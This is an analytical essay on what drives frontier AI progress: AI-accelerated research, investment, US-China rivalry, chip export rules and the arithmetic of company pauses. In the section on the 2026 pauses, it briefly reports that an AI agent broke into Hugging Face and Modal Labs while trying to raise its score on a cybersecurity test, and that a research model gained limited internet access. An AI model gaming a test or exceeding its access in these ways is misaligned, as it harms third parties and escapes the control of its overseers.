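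None of this shows how much faster the research goes. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, and thinking, reading and waiting for experiments take the other half, research would only double in speed even if coding took no time. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has made a similar argument about the jump in the amount of code Anthropic writes. OpenAI also warned that the pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as its figures for agents, and that some of the growth in experiments came from having more compute.

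People also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had gone faster. The tools have improved since then, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found signs that newer ones do help. When METR (2026) later surveyed people who use AI in their work, the median estimate was that AI tripled their speed but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gave reasons to think even that was too high.

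### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks with clear criteria for success. A small team with access to internal data worked from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, extended to models Anthropic had not released. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

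METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed evidence.

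Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, worked out what a doubling implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. Effective compute is training compute times efficiency. If only efficiency has sped up, it must be improving two to three times as fast as before for the total to go twice as fast. With the fourfold and sixfold rates above, the answer is 2.8.
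2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute is fixed, speed grows with the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. The easy ideas go first, and at double speed they go sooner. To keep up the new pace, AI must now be multiplying the researchers' labour by perhaps ten.

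This agrees with Anthropic employees' informal estimates of about twelve, though self-reports are weak evidence. The result also depends heavily on the second step's assumption that compute for experiments has not grown faster than before.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, rejects that assumption. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to buy them more compute for their experiments. In the model he uses,

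research speed = (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour alone would have to rise 7.4-fold to triple the speed. If research compute also triples, labour needs only to triple, and it then accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli himself estimates that AI's share at Anthropic is below half. He is talking about the compute Anthropic uses for experiments, so this does not contradict METR's finding on training compute. His estimate does mean that AI-driven acceleration depends partly on how much Anthropic spends.

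A different objection is that AI had little to do with the speed-up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up because agents weren't good enough in 2024. Perhaps Anthropic was late in getting the full benefit of reinforcement learning and was catching up with OpenAI, which would also explain why the speed-up looks smaller when METR includes every company.

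METR agrees that causes other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but disagrees about why the faster pace has continued. If Anthropic was catching up, its scores should continue along a straight, steeper line, whereas if AI is speeding up the research, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which is mild evidence for METR's explanation. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Results from a few more models should settle the matter, if Anthropic shares them.

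Anthropic has been more cautious about its current models. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it might imminently meet this threshold, and Cotra read METR's report as showing that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones.

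### Whether the loop can run away

If faster researchers build better models, and those models make researchers faster still, progress could in principle accelerate without limit. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to AI far beyond human abilities within a year. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, forecasts a less sudden change. In *Import AI 455* (2026), he gives at least a 60% chance that AI research will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028, a view he says he reached reluctantly.

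*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the mathematics of AI systems that help to improve their successors. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time between generations shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation of models made the next generation's improvement twice as large, but training and testing a model always took three months, progress would accelerate very quickly but never become infinite. The time needed for training, experiments and building data centres therefore matters as much as how capable the models are.

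AI progress also still depends on human decisions about money, because agents that design experiments need chips to run them on, and somebody has to buy the chips. People also choose the goal. OpenAI announced in the autumn of 2025 that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it said it had one. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's reasons for wanting this include help with making AI safe, but it adds that these reasons don't mean it should necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement.

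### If the money stopped

The opposing interpretation is that all these trends last only while investors and founders choose to pay for them. MacKenzie made the same argument about missile accuracy. Companies used the scaling laws to predict what their money would buy, and when the results matched the predictions, they spent more. Nobody has seen how fast AI improves when spending is flat, because it has never been flat since the transformer was introduced.

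The spending is under some strain. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2 for every dollar it earned. In December Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Todd's loop still works for such a company, but only if investors will cover the gap. Two slow months are too little evidence to conclude that they won't.

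The growth rates above give a rough idea of how much a loss of funding would slow progress. If companies stopped increasing their training compute but efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, effective compute would take 21 months to grow as much as it now grows in a year. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, because researchers had less compute for experiments and lost the methods that only help at large scale, the same growth would take nearly three years. For Anthropic, whose recent training runs have been smaller than outsiders assumed, losing experiments would probably hurt more than losing larger training runs.

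These delays are long compared with the months that separate the leading companies, which suggests that spending is one of the main causes of the current pace. But progress would continue in both cases. The published methods, trained models and data centres would survive a financial crash, and somebody could then rent the data centres cheaply. The company accounts do not show how much of the spending exists because the United States and China fear each other.

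## What governments and their rivalry contribute

If fear between the United States and China drives AI progress, there should be evidence of it beyond what the companies say. Governments would fund and direct much of the work, and spending would jump soon after a rival's advance. This happened with the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the crash programme five months after the first Soviet atomic test, and the government funded and ran it.

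Such signs would show only that rivalry increased effort, and more effort doesn't always produce more capability. Governments learned this in the 1980s, when they first raced one another in AI.

### The Fifth Generation and the American reply

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would hold conversations, translate between languages and reason from stored knowledge. The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Japanese electronics companies lent researchers to a central institute in Tokyo, which designed new machines to make huge numbers of these deductions at once.

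Japan's plan alarmed Americans. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that Japan could take the lead in computing. Feigenbaum had helped pioneer expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, and had co-founded companies that sold them. That October the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, with a planned budget of $600 million over five years. DARPA promised the Army a driverless vehicle, the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots and the Navy a system for managing battles. Britain started its own programme, Alvey, the same year. Public funding therefore jumped after a rival's announcement, although Japan was an ally and the fear was mostly commercial.

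Neither project met its goals. Japan spent about $400 million, and its machines were good at logical deduction, but ordinary computers were improving so fast that few people needed special ones. When the project ended in 1992, the ministry offered the software free to anyone. DARPA spent about an extra $1 billion on computer research over ten years. Its driverless vehicle could follow a road slowly. From 1987, new managers cut AI funding and spent more on fast computers. In their 2002 history *Strategic Computing*, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman concluded that the initiative produced significant technical successes but never achieved machine intelligence.

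Rivalry led the United States and Japan to fund a great deal of work, but nobody had a method that turned more money into greater general ability. Both countries bet mainly on rules and logic that people wrote by hand. Neural networks, which later succeeded, needed far more computing power than anyone had. DARPA supported driverless vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, where Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer in 1989, but this was a minor part of the programme. DARPA cut its AI funding five years before Japan's project ended, so disappointment with the technology probably contributed more to the cut than any easing of the rivalry.

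These cases support technical momentum, but the failures of the 1980s are weak evidence of what a state could do today if it spent heavily. With scaling laws, a government that entered the race now would have a much better idea of what its money would buy than Japan did in 1982.

### American public money

The American government has not spent heavily on frontier AI. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. Fear of China was one reason. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, warned that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition and called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. But the compute that companies used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year over the same period.

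Most of this money also pays for using AI rather than training better models. Palantir, which won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, sells software that lets armed forces use data and other companies' models. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Amazon alone planned to invest about a thousand times that amount in 2026.

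The armed forces don't always use the newest systems either. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites reports that American officers planned recent operations against Iran with a Claude model that was 20 months old. Approving a model for classified military work can take more than a year. By then newer models are available, so military demand can't be driving month-to-month progress at the frontier.

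DeepSeek's R1 is the best test of whether spending jumps after a rival's advance. The Chinese company released the model on 20 January 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors worried that cheap models would need fewer chips. The Chinese advance therefore first threatened to reduce American spending. President Trump called the release a wake-up call, and the large American companies went on to announce very high spending for the year, but much of it was already planned. Microsoft had said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year, and OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate data centre project on 21 January, before the fall in Nvidia's shares.

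R1 did affect how soon products came out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". But OpenAI was responding to a company that might take its customers, and it would have done so even if the two governments had been friends.

The political reaction is harder to interpret. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said DeepSeek's R1 model showed that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1, so the model can't have been the reason, though it gave officials a better argument for a decision they had already made.

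The government helps the companies mainly by giving them permission to build. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster approval of data centres and fewer regulations, and it discouraged states from passing their own AI laws. This costs taxpayers little but could matter a lot. Epoch AI found that record capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, permits that brought all the largest data centres forward by three months would raise the record on any given date by about 35% (2^(3/7) ≈ 1.35). Nobody has measured how many months the permits save, and delays in getting electricity and equipment may cancel out some of the gain.

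### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon banned its own use of models from Anthropic, a leading developer, although a government in a race should want the best systems its companies can make and might be expected to direct how they make them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the military from using Claude to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans en masse. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to require "any lawful use" in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's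 products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had issued designations against it under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's worry that an overly restricted model could shut down and cause a military operation to fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

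The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

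Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Yet in December its Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that Raschka used to compare models. A company can therefore stay at the frontier without selling to its own country's military, which a maker of nuclear missiles could not have done.

Rivalry could still explain why the Pentagon wanted a model without restrictions, since its officials want to be able to fight a strong enemy. In that case, rivalry would affect what companies allow their systems to do. But the dispute was about the terms of use, not how fast Anthropic should improve its models.

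### What China's leaders want

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Americans often cite the plan as the start of the race, but it came out years before ChatGPT, and being a world leader could mean many things.

Later documents put more weight on adoption. Transformer found no mention of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national strategy. The initiative concentrates on getting AI into industry and helping with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the main planning agency has compared AI to electricity and the steam engine. A Politburo meeting in April 2023 did say that China should attach importance to general AI. But the Chinese term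 can also mean "general-purpose AI", so translations may make such statements sound closer to Silicon Valley's ambitions than they are.

Documents are weak evidence about secret intentions, and an American economic plan would not have revealed the Manhattan Project. The Chinese government's actions are better evidence. It has not gathered the country's scarce chips into one large project, which it would probably have to do to overtake the American companies. It has also made its own developers wait for chips. According to Graylin, Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, but Beijing required companies to get approval first, and as of spring 2026 Nvidia had apparently sold none. A government that thought the next two years would decide everything would have bought the chips, so Beijing may care more about having its own chip industry in ten years.

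In semiconductors, Chinese state spending has clearly followed the rivalry. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes a third round of government funding, worth $47.5 billion, announced in May 2024 after the United States had begun restricting exports. The amounts were already rising before the American controls of October 2022, from roughly $20 billion in the 2014 round to $29 billion in the 2019 round.

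Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, describes the AI developers there as commercial rivals fighting to survive. Alibaba publishes its models to sell cloud services, DeepSeek to attract researchers, and MiniMax to win over software developers. He says neither government had much idea of what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. He concedes that the state can redirect these companies when it thinks something important is at stake, and that it has recently pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

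Drexel (2026) is much more hostile to Beijing in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, but describes similar behaviour. He calls China an aggressive fast follower whose companies trail American ones by months at a fraction of the cost. If that is right, Chinese policy may be doing more to spread AI than to advance the frontier.

### Distillation

One way to follow quickly is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It costs much less than developing the same skills from scratch, because a developer can use one expensive answer many times. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and companies everywhere use it on their own models.

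Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to see how common distillation was. Their report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), gives an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. The documents show Beijing encouraging distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, which fits the emphasis on adoption.

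Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Graylin doubts the American view because researchers in China now publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. That shows they could make progress on their own, but not how much they relied on distillation.

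In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic became better at blocking distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards. This comes from one unnamed person, and developers of very large models miss dates for many reasons. In the same month Z.ai released a smaller model, which it says can match models three or four times its size because of a new design. Losing access to answers from American models seems to have slowed Z.ai but not stopped it.

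Knowledge also passes from Chinese companies to American ones. The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which anyone could download. Chinese companies publish their methods and American ones mostly don't, so American developers can learn from Chinese companies without distilling their models.

### The chip rule as a test

Most Chinese models still run on Nvidia chips, and Graylin puts Chinese chips one to two generations behind the best foreign ones. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies got round this by renting chips in data centres abroad, which involved no imports. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that one operator ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor.

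On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a combined performance rating of 12 million, and operators can't avoid it by splitting the chips among linked sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though not for those going to qualifying American companies.

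An Nvidia H100, the leading chip of 2023, has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Running at a third of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about two and a half years to perform the 2 × 10^25 operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4. A Chinese company that stayed below the threshold could still run a useful service or train small models, but it could not train anything near the frontier at that one site.

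Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' sources. If each release still brought the company within two months of the leaders, as Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly did, the rule would put Moonshot another three months behind on average. With six months between releases, the gap would grow from two months to eight before the next model, averaging five. With twelve months between them, it would grow to fourteen, averaging eight. But if each release were only as big an improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its old speed and fall six months further behind every year. The outcome will probably depend on how much it can still learn from American models.

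These forecasts come from people whose companies want the rule withdrawn, though some Chinese executives may have the opposite reason to play it down to investors. The rule was less than three weeks old in early December, and the licence deadline for existing data centres is in February 2027. American policy has changed direction before. The Biden administration wrote a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the scheme, and the new rule formally repeals most of it.

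If the rule works, it will show that one state can slow another's companies by months, and perhaps by more over several years. The United States can do this because nearly all the best chips depend on American technology. No government had that much control over the materials for a hydrogen bomb. But the companies the rule slows are followers, so its effect on the frontier should be small and could even be slightly positive. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7%, to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and 24 November. Other things also affect that price, but chips that Chinese companies cannot use may make computing cheaper for everyone else.

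Over time, restrictions give China a stronger reason to build its own chips, and once it has them, the United States will have lost its main means of slowing Chinese AI. Rivalry therefore slows Chinese AI at first and speeds it up later.

### Who promoted the race

Some critics think AI companies created the story of rivalry between states, because much of the case for it comes from people who sell AI. Transformer traces the story to 2017, when the defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank responded to China's national plan with a sponsored magazine article comparing the situation to the space race. That year, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, at a Senate hearing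 after Facebook's data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

The argument has often appeared when Congress or a state was considering new rules. The AI Now Institute says the argument has been used against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would help China take the lead. The governor vetoed the bill, but he said he did so because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. It is hard to know whether the China argument affected his decision.

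Werner noticed in 2024 that AI companies had stopped describing their work as a benefit to all humanity and begun describing it as a contest with China. She thinks that was almost the only way to get both American parties to support large public spending. She also believes AI is too powerful to let a rival take the lead, but like Rendall and colleagues, she objects that this language could create the race.

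Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded some of the institutions whose staff shaped the export controls. The outlet discloses this, and its article criticises those institutions.

There is good reason to think the fear is real, whoever first promoted it. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports on another Reuters review, which examined more than 80 papers and patents and found Chinese military researchers training systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That finding gives American officials reason to worry even if nobody promotes the fear. Graylin thinks Washington has misunderstood the race but accepts that the competition and the security concerns are genuine.

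Export controls are even better evidence, because they have hurt some of the largest American technology companies. AI Now says chip restrictions left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy", and Nvidia called the controls misguided. The United States tightened them again in November 2026 with a rule written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). If companies had invented the threat to win favours, the government probably wouldn't keep acting on it at Nvidia's expense. But Anthropic asked for tighter controls, which also hold back its Chinese competitors, so the industry as a whole didn't lose.

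Fear of China now affects American policy, whether or not companies first encouraged that fear, and the policy affects China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told her that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

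Discouraging regulation may be the largest effect rivalry has had on the frontier so far, and it is also the hardest to measure. The American bills that companies opposed by citing competition with China were fairly mild. SB 1047 would have required testing before release, which might have delayed products by weeks but would hardly have changed how fast companies trained the next model. The effect could be much greater if fear of China kept politicians from ever proposing stricter limits, but there would be no record of the bills they didn't write.

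## What happens when one company or one country slows down

When a law in one country or a decision by one company slows AI development, developers elsewhere can carry on. The delay to frontier progress depends mostly on how far ahead the slowed developers were and how fast the others move without them.

### The arithmetic of a pause

Suppose the leading developer is L months ahead of the next one and stops all work on better models for P months. If the pause is shorter than the lead, nobody overtakes the leader, and the frontier ends up P months behind schedule. If the pause is longer, the followers catch up after L months and then advance the frontier themselves, so it ends up only L months behind schedule. With a lead of four months, a six-month pause delays the frontier by four months, and the former leader resumes work two months behind its rivals.

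This assumes that the followers keep their usual speed. They may lose spillovers, because the leader no longer produces new models for them to study or shows them what is possible. If they move at a fraction s of their usual speed, they need L/s months to draw level, and the formula becomes

delay = min(P, L/s)

If the leader is four months ahead (L = 4) and pauses for six months (P = 6), followers working at 80% speed (s = 0.8) need five months to reach the point where it stopped. The pause therefore delays the frontier by five months, instead of the four it would take followers at full speed.

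That still assumes the followers return to full speed once they catch up, perhaps because several of them are then in front and learn from one another. If they stay at 0.8 of full speed, the sixth month of the pause brings only 0.8 months of progress and the delay is 5.2 months. For any pause longer than L/s, if followers stay at speed s throughout, the delay is L + (1 − s)P.

The followers could also speed up. A leader that stops may lose customers and staff to its rivals, and other buyers get the chips it would have bought. If this made the followers 25% faster, they would catch up after 3.2 months, and the pause would delay the frontier by less than the original lead.

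### How far ahead the leaders are

Nobody outside the leading companies can measure L properly, because the companies keep their strongest models private. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

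Amodei's range for China's lag includes Epoch AI's average of seven months but is longer than the two to three months Raschka measured for public models. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks the new barriers to distillation have begun to widen the gap.

The table shows the longest delay a full halt could cause for several possible leads, assuming followers return to full speed once they catch up. The values of s are illustrative.

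| Who halts | Lead in months | Limit if s = 1 | Limit if s = 0.8 | Limit if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, barely ahead | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| One company, well ahead | 3 | 3 | 3.8 | 6 |
| All American companies, average lead | 7 | 7 | 8.8 | 14 |
| All American companies, long lead | 12 | 12 | 15 | 24 |

A government that stopped all its own companies could gain several times as much time as any one company could by stopping alone, because the nearest developer still working would be much further behind.

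The value of s probably differs between the rows too. The leading American companies are nearly level and do much of the same research, so losing one of them might hardly slow the rest. Chinese developers rely more on American models, and a national halt would cut off all new ones. A value of 0.5 matches the most pessimistic reading of Moonshot's forecast for the November chip rule, though that forecast was about losing computing power, not about having fewer models to learn from.

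A follower can distil the leader's existing models throughout the pause, but it learns less from them as it approaches their level. The first half of the gap may therefore close at nearly full speed and the second half more slowly.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI was the first to pause its model training. In July, an AI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and the cloud company Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said the breach had forced the pause.

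The same month, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause delayed the frontier by at most eleven days if OpenAI was in the lead at the time, and had almost no direct effect on it if Anthropic was ahead.

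No incident prompted Anthropic's slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive set out a plan for AI legislation and several steps the company had already taken. The main step was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it pursues the goals people intend) and to protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic would postpone the training further if needed. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models.

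Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

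The estimate is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its researchers keep looking for better methods in November and December, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, it improves by about 23% in six weeks. The company can also keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that reinforcement learning on already pretrained models would be enough to produce an AI that matches the best human researchers.

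For six weeks, Anthropic's researchers go without the help they would have had from a better model. If that made research 6% slower for 42 days, Anthropic would lose about two and a half days of research, which matches the group's estimate.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found something similar when they tested waiting periods in the group's model. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities.) A 14-day wait after each new model delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. While researchers wait to use the newest model, they still have the previous one, which is only slightly worse. The total delay is longer than a single wait because researchers have to wait again for each new generation of models.

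None of these figures comes from observation. Gould and Bostock used the same model as Lifland, so their work isn't an independent check. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic has offered, and its estimate covers only the pretraining delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment and related projects. Losing those people could slow Anthropic's research more than delaying one training run.

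One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on their later training anyway. Another replied that cheating would be risky after such a public statement, because an employee would probably expose it. Both could be right, since the pause could have been honest and also have come at a convenient time.

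Stopping research itself would matter far more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), an example company spends 64% of its compute on research into better capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration caused by AI doing AI research) by about a year.

### What restraint can gain

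The first reason for a company to slow down is to gain time for safety work. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Amodei thought an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the danger. A company that is one month ahead cannot gain a year by stopping on its own. Lifland objects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than even the whole American lead over China.

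However, restraint can help safety without delaying the frontier. The 100 people Anthropic moved can work on alignment whether or not OpenAI slows down. The value of a pause then depends on how the company uses it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that companies needed to use the time to build serious preventive controls, "which still seem to be missing". Some safety research requires capable models to study, so a company that stops development completely may slow that research too.

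A second reason is to set an example, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top." He asks the many people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is a plausible way to spread practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing risk assessments. But a company that pauses loses part of its lead, and there is not yet a clear case of one company pausing because another did.

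Amodei admits that the example works best when Anthropic is in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues in reply that Anthropic is persuading others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that the practices are not good enough to justify that race.

That admission also suggests a third reason to slow down, which is to give followers less to learn from. York thought this would have slowed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In AI, a company can get part of the benefit without halting its research by keeping new models to itself, so that rivals can't distil them or see what they can do. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which should lower s for its followers.

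### Handing over the lead

The most common objection to a unilateral pause is that it lets less careful developers go first. Decker makes a version of this argument in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He argues that safety measures take money and time, which a company can spare only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, he says, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, whose founders argue that full automation is inevitable, sponsored the post, though Decker says that his views are independent.

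The objection is strongest against the strategy that the blogger Scott Alexander named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his position. Alexander supports a global pause but expects that it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he wants companies that worry about safety to be at the front, and he thinks SURA would remove them. Mowshowitz agrees with preparing for a race that nobody manages to stop, but disagrees that modest amounts of quitting and protest would hurt those preparations much.

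*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) argues against the fallback plan, in which good companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before their rivals catch up. The essay compares this plan with an openly nationalist argument for winning the race and finds that, despite their different tones, both tell people to accelerate because they are the good guys. Each company that reasons this way gives its rivals another reason to hurry.

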